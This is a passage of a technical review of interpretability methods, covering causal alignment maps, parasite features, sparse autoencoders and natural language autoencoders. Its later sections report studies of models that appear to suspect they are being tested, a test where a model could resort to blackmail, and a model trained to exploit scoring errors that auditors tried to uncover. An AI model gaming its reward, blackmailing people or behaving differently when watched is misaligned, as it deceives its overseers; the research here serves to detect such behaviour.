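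*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved the scores for locating variables in a later competition based on the benchmark. The models may store some variables in ways that linear maps miss, or the improvement may come from the extra flexibility that let Sutter and colleagues align algorithms with untrained networks. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by running the winning methods on randomly initialised copies of the same models, with test inputs that share no names or symbols with the training inputs.

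## Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

Allowing only linear alignment maps rules out the lookup tables that can fit almost any algorithm to a network. But a swap made through a linear map can still produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can then be high even if the network fails Harding's Use condition for the concept.

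### A direction made of two unrelated parts

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem in a network small enough to check by hand. For an input x, its three hidden units take the values h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. The output is 2 × h2 + h3, which equals x, so only h3 passes the input to the output. h1 is disconnected, because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. h2 is dormant, because it could change the output but is 0 for every input.

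Suppose the base input is 1, with activation (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, with activation (5, 0, 5). A researcher swaps only the component along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. This adds 2 to both units, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the direction seems to store the input. But the output changed because the swap carried a difference in h1, which has no effect, into h2, which normally never changes. Swapping all of h1 and h2 gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

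Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that a few attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, seemed to contribute little. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations form a null space, where changes don't affect its output.

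The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name position among the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs at each token position. They then removed part of each direction and repeated the swaps. They removed the disconnected part of the MLP direction. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so there they removed the part that three important attention heads don't read.

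| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
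| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The preference is the log-odds of the right name over the other, so a reduction of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. In the residual stream, all three swaps work. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so the MLP direction's effect was not just overfitting to the training examples.

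Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. They argue that such a direction probably exists in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and that it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task. Such a direction can also make a larger GPT-2 model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

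### What the dispute turns on

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that natural activations fill only part of the activation space, and that this part may overlap the null space of later layers. A direction that faithfully represents a variable can therefore also have a component in that null space.

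Their example is h3, the unit that actually passes on the input in the small network. The output depends only on the component of the activation along (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of h3's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along this part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect, so the test would wrongly reject h3.

That figure comes from leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1, and if we rescale the connected part to that length, the swap changes the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the result worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. Their objection still holds in another form, because the connected part of the illusory direction also lies along (0, 2, 1) and passes the rescaled test equally well. In a network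 with a single output number, the test can't distinguish the two directions.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they interpret an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They note that the preference measure can fall by half without any change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so three with an effect of this size could together change the answer. The objection to the factual experiment is stronger, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and could succeed by learning to return the source's answer.

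The two groups largely agree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The groups disagree about which parts of a network an explanation should treat as units. We can describe the small network as computing x − x + x, with one direction adding a copy of the input and another subtracting it. If we rotate the axes accordingly, the suspicious direction takes over the role of h3.

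Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network. They argue that in a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix MLPs with other components that do different jobs. They also doubt that networks often contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. Their view seems more convincing for GPT-2, because the result with random weights shows that the direction doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. But removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test by itself. Swapping the whole layer gives clearer evidence, because it works in the residual stream and fails in the MLP.

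### Parasite features

An unfaithful direction doesn't need a null space. *Parasite Features* describes a wider class of cases, in which the network may use both parts of the direction, but for unrelated purposes. It defines two kinds of direction:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property. The activation's component along it is above a threshold δ_disc for every input with the property, and below −δ_disc for every input without it.
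- A steering direction controls some aspect of the output. The network behaves one way whenever the component along it is above a threshold δ_steer, and the other way whenever it is below −δ_steer.

An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it combines a direction that distinguishes a property's values with a causally independent direction that steers the output. The property then appears to control the output.

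For example, a language model might make verbs agree with their subjects in number, so that it continues "The man next to the counter" with "is". We could add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. If the neuron has no outgoing connections, the model behaves exactly as before. An absurd hypothesis about this model is that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

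The relevant part of the activation is (g, n), where g is the gender neuron and n is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). Suppose the alignment map uses the coordinates g and n − g, which are −1 and 0 for "the man". Swapping in the woman's value of g changes them to 1 and 0. Inverting the map then gives n = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model continues with "are". Gender now seems to control the verb, even though the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

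This map is linear but not a rotation. A rotation that combined g and n equally would move the man's activation only to (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural. If the gender neuron took the values −3 and 3 instead, the rotation would move the activation to (0, 2) and would also succeed.

#### When a linear map can join two directions

*Parasite Features* proves that such a map exists under fairly mild conditions. Swapping one coordinate under any linear map has the form

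h′ = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w,

where r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction it writes to. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, but a general linear map only requires r · w = 1. So r can be the discriminative direction, while w has a component of any chosen size κ along the steering direction.

The size of κ has to meet two requirements. If the base and source differ in the property, their components along r differ by more than 2δ_disc, so the swap moves the activation by more than 2κδ_disc along the steering direction. This has to be enough to carry any natural activation past the opposite threshold, a distance of at most ε_max + δ_steer, where ε_max is the largest natural component along the steering direction in either sense. If the base and source share the property, the swap moves the activation by at most κ × ε_spread, where ε_spread is the widest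 spread within either group along r. This has to be less than ε_gap, the smallest distance from any natural activation to a steering threshold. A suitable κ exists if

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc).

Suppose δ_disc is 5, each group has a spread of 2, natural activations lie within 1 of zero along the steering direction, and δ_steer is 3. Then ε_gap is 2, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.4, so the condition holds. With κ = 0.5, swaps between groups move the activation by more than 5, enough to cross the threshold from any starting point, while swaps within a group move it by at most 1, which is never enough.

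By the theorem, when this condition holds and the two directions aren't parallel, an algorithm linking the property to the output is a causal abstraction of the network under some invertible linear map. This holds even if the directions are at right angles and concern unrelated concepts. A second theorem covers rotations. Because rotations can't amplify a difference, δ_disc itself must exceed ε_max + δ_steer. The groups must also be compact along both directions.

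The proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. The gender example doesn't meet this assumption, because the model continues "The woman" with "is" where the absurd algorithm predicts "are". The map therefore can't make the whole algorithm fit, even though it can make swaps between genders change the verb.

#### Gender and verb number in pythia-1b

The first experiment in *Parasite Features* tried to find the gender-to-number connection in pythia-1b, a language model with a billion parameters and no added neuron. Every sentence had a singular subject. The researchers trained swaps between a masculine and a feminine subject to change the verb's number, and swaps between subjects of the same gender to leave it unchanged. Their alignment maps rotated the whole activation, then applied a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates and swapped one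 of them. These maps are only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

On held-out sentences, the swaps strongly shifted the odds towards the predicted verb form in many layers, and did so more consistently than swaps that used only rotations. In another model, Qwen2-1.5b, the swaps changed the odds in the best layer by a factor of about 17, compared with 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 12 with either kind of map, so restricting the maps to rotations might not have prevented the false result there.

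In a further experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They found a map under which swapping between food and entertainment changed the model's judgement. The swap multiplied the odds by about 37, although all the test nouns and adjectives were new. Parasite features can therefore generalise to new words, since a direction that separates food from entertainment will also do so for nouns that weren't in the training set.

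#### Carrying the one in Llama 3.1 8B

The false result about gender is harmless because nobody would seriously propose that gender determines verb number. The second experiment concerns a variable that researchers had good reason to expect. In 27 + 64, the units digits add up to more than 9, so the tens digit increases by one. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes a hypothesis that language models compute this "carry-one" variable. If they do, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

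Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, but earlier attempts to locate the carry variable with rotations had failed. Using slightly richer maps, the researchers got strong results in many layers, with the best in layer 20. If they had looked only at interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), they might have concluded that rotations were too restrictive and that they had now found the carry variable.

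To see how the map worked, they moved activations to points across the plane formed by its two special coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. In this intervention landscape, natural activations formed two clusters, one for sums with a carry and one for sums without, and both lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The regions where the intervention added or subtracted 10 lay in directions at right angles to the line between the clusters, where there were no natural activations. So moving an activation from one cluster to the other didn't change the answer, just as swapping both h1 and h2 didn't change it in the small network.

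The researchers made the same plot for number agreement, which pythia-1b does use. Each cluster lay inside the region that produced its own output, so the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also controlled the verb.

They then trained maps in which the carry variable would change the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9. Each succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. A real carry can only change the answer by 10, so the other nine maps must be spurious, and the success of the map for 10 is no longer good evidence that the network represents the carry.

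The case for calling the carry result a parasite is still weaker than it was for gender and number. *Parasite Features* defines causal independence only informally. It suggests that one sign is that the two concepts are unrelated, but the carry and the tens digit are plainly related. The evidence is the landscape, the maps for other amounts, and an ablation. The paper acknowledges that Llama may also represent the carry elsewhere or nonlinearly.

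### Why ablation does not settle the matter

In the ablation, the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace from the activations at layer 20. This lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random subspaces of the same size instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. Removing the supposed carry variable therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than removing a random subspace did, but far less than one would expect if the model depended on that variable to carry.

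This is good evidence that addition doesn't need the subspace, but the model may still normally use it to add if backup mechanisms made up for its loss. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues more generally that counterfactual tests miss causes when several are independently sufficient for the same effect. If a model computed the carry in two places and either was enough, removing just one copy would leave the answer unchanged, so each would look irrelevant even though removing both would damage the model's arithmetic.

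Ablation and concept erasure can also make a concept seem to affect a model's output when it doesn't. For example, removing a subspace that contained both a language model's gender direction and its number direction would harm its grammar, but this wouldn't show that gender affects the verb's form.

### Activations that the network never produces

When the swap in the small network works, it produces the activation (3, 2, 1), which no input could produce because h2 is 0 for every input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such activations divergent and argues that they are a normal result of intervening. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce activations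 outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. It also measured divergence for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with sparse autoencoders, and a version of DAS. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

Divergence from natural activations is harmless to most claims if it lies in directions that don't affect behaviour. It can also be harmless when a swap separates two variables that normally vary together. The new combination may never occur naturally, but if later layers respond only to the sign of one variable, and the swap leaves that sign unchanged, the network processes the altered activation like a natural one.

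Harmful divergence activates what the paper calls hidden pathways. In its worked example, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three units switches on. Two of the units respond to natural members of A, and the third never switches on for a natural input. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to one member of B switches on only the third unit. The network then outputs "A", as the hypothesis predicts, but through a unit that it doesn't use to recognise natural members of A.

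An altered activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the network also receives a separate context signal. The same altered activation leads to a third answer, C, once that signal exceeds 0.75, whereas natural activations require a signal above 1.25. Testing only signals of 0.75 or below would not reveal this difference. The difference matters little for controlling the network in the contexts already tested, but a good deal for describing how the network normally works.

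One remedy is to train the alignment map with an added penalty that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a language-model experiment, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On artificial data, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also worked better on classes left out of their training. But the penalty applies to harmless divergence as well as harmful divergence, and a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

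Some parasite features involve no divergence. In the gender example, the swap changed the activation for "the man" to (1, 1), the same activation that "the women" would produce. The altered activation is natural, but changing only the subject's gender would never have produced it.

### Effects that depend on other components

Even if a component matters, the measured effect of changing it may depend on the rest of the network. Activation patching is an interchange intervention on one component, and researchers usually treat the resulting change in output as the effect that passes through that component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this change also includes interaction effects, which measure how much the component's influence depends on the states of other components.

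Suppose components A and B are both 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input. If the output is 1 only when both are 1, patching either alone changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. If the output is 1 when at least one of them is 1, patching either alone produces the whole change, so each seems fully responsible even though the other could have produced the same change. Reversing the base and the source reverses these conclusions, so the same components can seem important or irrelevant depending on the prompt.

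Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both kinds of error in the circuit that GPT-2 uses for indirect objects. They prove that the interaction grows with the distance between the original and patched activations, and that it is negligible when the network behaves almost linearly between them. Changing the estimator or the size of the component doesn't reliably remove the interaction, so they recommend reporting it. When it is large, a conclusion may hold only for certain prompts, and ranking components one at a time may miss mechanisms made up of several components.

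The same warning applies to a direction that DAS has matched to a concept. A low IIA may mean that the concept has an effect only in combination with something the researcher left unchanged, and a high IIA may depend on the states that the chosen base inputs produce in the other components.

### Four checks, and what each can miss

1. Plot the intervention landscape. Move activations around a plane that includes the swapped direction, and mark where natural activations lie. If the concept is faithful, moving an activation to the natural position for the concept's other value should change the output as predicted. A plane can miss a concept that occupies more than two dimensions. The plot also can't expose a correlate that the network really uses. The earlier classifier that relies on snow would produce a convincing landscape for "wolf" if snow appeared in every wolf photograph and no others.

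2. Ablate the subspace, and compare the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size. Little damage suggests that the network doesn't need the subspace, but the test can miss a variable that has a backup. Removing several candidates together may reveal one, though the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

3. Compare altered activations with natural ones, and look for units that switch on only after the intervention. This can expose hidden pathways, but not a parasite feature that moves one natural activation to the position of another. It can also raise false alarms about harmless differences. Repeating the intervention in varied contexts helps to find delayed effects, but nobody can test every context.

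4. Try to find a concept that the network should not have, using the same kind of map, the same layer and a similar amount of training. If the search succeeds, a high score for the real concept is weak evidence. It doesn't refute the real concept, since the same kind of map found both a spurious connection between gender and verb number in pythia-1b and the model's genuine number agreement. If the search fails, the real concept's score may still be spurious, because the gap-to-spread condition can hold for one pair of directions and not for another. Trying several absurd concepts, as in the addition experiment, makes this less likely.

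## Naming features found without a target concept

With probes and alignment maps, researchers start with a concept and look for activations that match it. They can also start with the activations, using an algorithm to find structure that a person or a language model then names. This can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, which is useful to an auditor who doesn't know what a network has learned. But the name may not fit the structure, and the network may not use the structure.

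### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into an internal code. In a sparse autoencoder the code is usually longer than the input, but only a few of its entries should be active at once. A typical version takes an activation h and computes

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D, which has length 1, is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

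‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The penalty λ Σ fᵢ pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives the usual reason for the long code: a network may represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The paper also points out that training does not reward features for being understandable to people. Many are understandable, but researchers have to establish that afterwards.

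The penalty can distort a concept that the network represents cleanly. Suppose a network adds a direction t to its activation whenever a picture shows a tree, and another direction o, at right angles to t, when the tree is an oak. With separate features for "tree" and "oak", the autoencoder rebuilds an oak's activation, t + o, from two features of strength 1, so Σ fᵢ is 2. If the oak feature points along t + o instead, it can rebuild the activation by itself with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty, and the tree feature stays inactive on oaks. Researchers call this absorption. If 30% of the trees are oaks, the tree feature misses 30% of the trees, even though "tree" looks like a perfect label because the feature is active only on trees.

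A concept represented by one feature in a small autoencoder may split into several more specific features in a larger one, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes. For example, a "tree" feature might be replaced by "oak", "spruce" and "birch" features. Researchers choose the number of features, so which of these concepts they find depends on that choice as well as on the network.

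### How features get their labels

To name a feature, a person or a language model reads the inputs that activate the feature most and describes what they have in common. OpenAI researchers automated this in 2023 for individual neurons in GPT-2, and others soon applied the method to sparse autoencoders. To score a label, a language model uses it to predict how active the feature will be on other text.

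A label can score well and still be wrong about most of the inputs that activate the feature. Suppose that, out of 100,000 sentences, a feature activates with strength 10 on 50 sentences about oaks and strength 1 on 950 sentences about wooden furniture. Anyone who reads only the 20 sentences that activate it most strongly will label it "oaks". Predictions based on that label can explain 84% of the variance in the feature's strength, because the few strong activations account for most of the variance. But 95% of the sentences that activate the feature are about furniture, and they contribute about two thirds of its total activation. Reading examples from the whole range of strengths would reveal the mistake.

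Predictive scoring also can't distinguish what a feature responds to from something that usually accompanies it. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers gave this warning, and that such a label may fail when the data change. For example, the label "wolf" would score well for a unit that responds to snow, if it were tested on photographs where wolves and snow appear together.

EleutherAI's *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?* describes a harsher test of labels, which is whether a network can run on them. The experimenters replaced the activations of units in part of a transformer with a language model's predictions of them, based on each unit's label and the surrounding text. This made the transformer's own predictions worse by about as much as setting the output of that part to zero. The results were similar with a sparse autoencoder. The labels may have been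 right about the general topic of each unit, but they left out details the network needed.

A better way to test a label is to predict how changing the feature will affect the model's output, then make the change. Researchers at Anthropic asked the company's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept this kind of test as the best available standard, but caution that the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model. The researchers tested the change on the model itself, however, so if the substitute had been badly wrong, the predicted effects probably wouldn't have occurred.

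Sparse autoencoders performed worse than distributed alignment search in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can outperform simple baselines at steering (changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations). These results are compatible because parasite features can also steer a model.

### Features of the data and features of the model

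Some critics object to any method that breaks down one layer's activations without looking at how later layers use them. They argue that it will find features of the activations that may not be features of the model, because activations reflect patterns in the data whether or not the network has learned them.

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs x + y. In all its data, y equals x², so the activations lie on a parabola. The curve plays no part in the network's computation, since the network would add 3 and 5 the same way it adds 3 and 9. But a sparse autoencoder may cut the curve into short segments and give each one a feature, and a researcher might then conclude that the network represents positions on a parabola.

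Structure that affects a network's output can also be impossible to identify from the activations alone. Suppose a layer uses ten units to approximate x², and the next layer takes only one weighted sum of them. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space then affects the output, but the activations vary in other directions too, and only the next layer's weights show which direction it is.

Sparse autoencoders may also merge variables that the network treats separately. Suppose pictures show red or blue squares or circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. By the same arithmetic as for oaks, an autoencoder with four features will tend to learn one for each combination, such as "red square", rather than one each for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". Another network could have identical activations in this layer but use the combinations, so analysing this layer alone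 can't show which division a network uses. The tendency to learn combinations depends on the size of the dictionary. With ten colours and ten shapes, an autoencoder limited to 20 features can't have one for each of the 100 combinations.

Defenders reply that researchers can steer or remove a feature to find out whether the network uses it. They also say that dividing the same content differently is often harmless. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so someone who finds both still learns that the network distinguishes colours. Critics answer that the same defence applies to the raw units, which contain everything the network represents and lose nothing in reconstruction. Researchers would still have to work out from later layers how to combine those units, which is the work the features were supposed to save them.

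The defenders have the better case about which human concepts the activations carry. But showing that the network uses a concept requires the same causal evidence for a feature as for a probe's direction. Some methods use such evidence to find features. In the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the ten units always points along the one direction that affects the output, so a method that used gradients could find it. Transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input, capture some of the computation but don't solve the problem. If a layer only rotated the parabola, a transcoder could still learn a feature for each segment.

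### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that needs no separate labelling step because its internal code is English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation h, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a description z of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor, R, reads only the description and outputs an estimate of the activation. Together they are trained to minimise the average of

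‖h − R(z)‖².

Researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus this error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation.

Training starts with examples from another Claude model, which reads a passage and guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of it. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This stage alone explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. In the main stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activations accurately, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. A penalty on the KL divergence from the verbalizer's starting behaviour helps keep the text readable. For three Claude models, the method explained 60% to 80% of the variance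 in activations from one layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

#### Why reconstruction does not make a description true

Suppose the verbalizer wrote "car" for every activation about trees and "tree" for every activation about cars. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn to reverse the swap, and the error would be no higher than with accurate descriptions. Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. The loss requires only that the description z identify the activation h. So z can work like the scrambled code for coin flips, which determined the coin without describing it, even though z reads like an explanation.

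*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much the starting examples matter. The experimenters trained one autoencoder normally on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and another on examples that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The normal one explained 70% of the variance and the other 68%, although 99.3% of the latter's claims about the text were false or nonsensical. The false examples did usually quote the last word of the passage correctly, and a version trained only on descriptions of the ending explained 67%, so a small amount of accurate text may account for much of the explained variance. During reinforcement learning, the share of the normally trained autoencoder's claims that a language model judged true also fell, from 21% to 7.6%, while reconstruction improved.

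The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, does better. Its claims about a passage's theme are right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named people or things and 24% for claims about details. But it explains 61% of the variance, less than the small Qwen autoencoder, so ranking the two by reconstruction would favor the one with far more false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge these errors and recommend reading the descriptions for themes, especially ones that recur at several positions in the text.

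A description can identify an activation just by getting the theme right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to test which description fits an activation best. The verbalizer's description fit better than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It fit better than a version altered to include one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The experiment counted the verbalizer's description as true, but some of the altered claims had probably been false to begin with, which would pull the result towards 50%. The experiment still shows that identifying an activation perfectly is little evidence that each claim in the description is right.

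Researchers disagree about how much the reconstruction depends on specific claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a Qwen autoencoder. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because the test detected a topic known to be present just 28% of the time. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, the true share is about 7%. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* seems to find the opposite. Replacing names, numbers and quotations lowered the variance explained by 22 percentage points, even though about 90% of such details were false. Rewriting topics and style lowered it by only 7 points. Both results could be right, because the second experiment replaced all the details of a description together. If several details point to the same topic,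 changing one would affect the reconstruction much less than changing all of them.

False details might also work as a private code between the two models. Dingeto found this in all five standard runs on artificial data, where the contents of each activation were known. The original reconstructor depended on certain false words that a separately trained one mostly ignored. Evidence from ordinary text is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French hardly reduced the variance explained, and Denamganaï got a similar result by having another model rewrite them.

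One proposed remedy is to reward the verbalizer for names and numbers that occur in the original text. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that this raised the share of names and numbers in the descriptions that occur in the text from 12% to 42%, without harming reconstruction. The descriptions became more accurate about the input, which a reader could have checked anyway. This result doesn't show whether they also became more accurate about the model's computation.

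#### What interventions and audits add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions causally. The verbalizer's description of Opus 4.6's activation before the second line of a couplet suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with a mouse-related rhyme about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstructed one didn't change the rhyme, though it did in Haiku 3.5 at a layer that earlier work had linked to planning.

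In another case, the model had been told that even numbers earn a reward, and it often gave an even number when asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence of a belief about rewards. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added direction may act like an instruction that even numbers are penalised, and that the intervention would have the same effect on an inclination towards certain outputs. The intervention shows that the activation affects the choice, but the effect is consistent with several descriptions of the activation.

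The same ambiguity affects the method's best-known use, detecting whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce these signs, and steering the model towards or against awareness of testing changed them in the expected direction. Something in the activations therefore differs between the two settings, but as Šekrst and Geld object, it could reflect the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested. The method can also miss suspicion. On a test in which the model could resort to blackmail, the model expressed suspicion in writing in more transcripts than the method flagged.

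Audits can show that descriptions are useful even if some of them are false. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed errors in the systems that score AI responses, which led to habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor then tried to find the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. It succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, but less than 3% of the time with other tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text had features for individual habits but none for the general idea of exploiting scoring errors. The free-text descriptions therefore revealed a concept that the fixed set of features lacked.

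### Decoders that answer questions

Researchers can also ask a decoder specific questions about a model's activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) train a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. To make training data, they give a model an instruction, such as "act like a pirate", followed by a message asking what colour the sky is. The decoder learns to answer questions like "How will the assistant speak?" from the activations. In part of the data, it receives only the activations for the message, so it can't simply read the instruction. A decoder for Llama 3 8B, trained on 16,732 examples, beat linear probes by an average of 32.2 percentage points at extracting facts about a subject.

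Part of that advantage may come from the decoder's existing knowledge. In one example, the decoder is given activations from a phrase about the basketball player LeBron James and asked which sport he plays. A decoder that recognises the name can answer "basketball" even if the activations don't contain the sport. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the general problem: a decoder can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this. In Pan and colleagues' harder task of uncovering hidden instructions, the decoder beat GPT-4 by 10.8 points, even though GPT-4 saw both the user's message and the reply. This is better evidence that the decoder used information from the activations that wasn't in the visible text.

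Slava Chalnev independently invented a version of the natural language autoencoder and compared its descriptions with supervised probes in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Another language model used each description to answer a yes-or-no question. The table shows accuracy on activations from the last word of a text.

| Property | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
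| Gender of the person described | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| About sports or not | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Adding other languages to the training data raised the last figure to 78.5%, still well below the probe's. On sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the exact answer, though a probe could read the answer's first digit perfectly. A description that omits a concept is therefore poor evidence that the activation lacks it. A probe works better for a concept chosen in advance, and Chalnev recommends using one.

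Later decoders, called activation oracles, are trained on a wider range of questions. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports the best results so far on three of four auditing tasks, including uncovering secrets fine-tuned into a model. The oracles' answers need the same caution. In an informal check in the accompanying paper of the same name (2025), an oracle flagged three statements in a model's account of the film *Her* as doubtful, including two of the account's three factual errors. Asking the model itself about its accuracy worked about as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who trained their own oracles, found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10 points. They also note that a question gives the decoder a cue for inventing an answer, while a verbalizer that mentions Russian unasked has had no such cue.

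### When a feature is fixed by the data

If two training runs produce different features from the same activations, a name given to a feature in one run may not apply to anything in the other. Identifiability theory studies when this can't happen. A feature is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions about how they were generated determine it, except for harmless changes such as reordering the features or rescaling one of them. Many identifiability results assume that each underlying variable has one coordinate of its own. Feature splitting suggests that this assumption often fails for sparse autoencoders.

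A weaker guarantee applies to blocks of coordinates. Suppose a network stores the day of the week as a position on a circle, which takes two coordinates. Another training run could rotate the circle and fit the data equally well. A name for one coordinate, such as "early in the week", would no longer apply after the rotation, but the two coordinates together would still encode the day.

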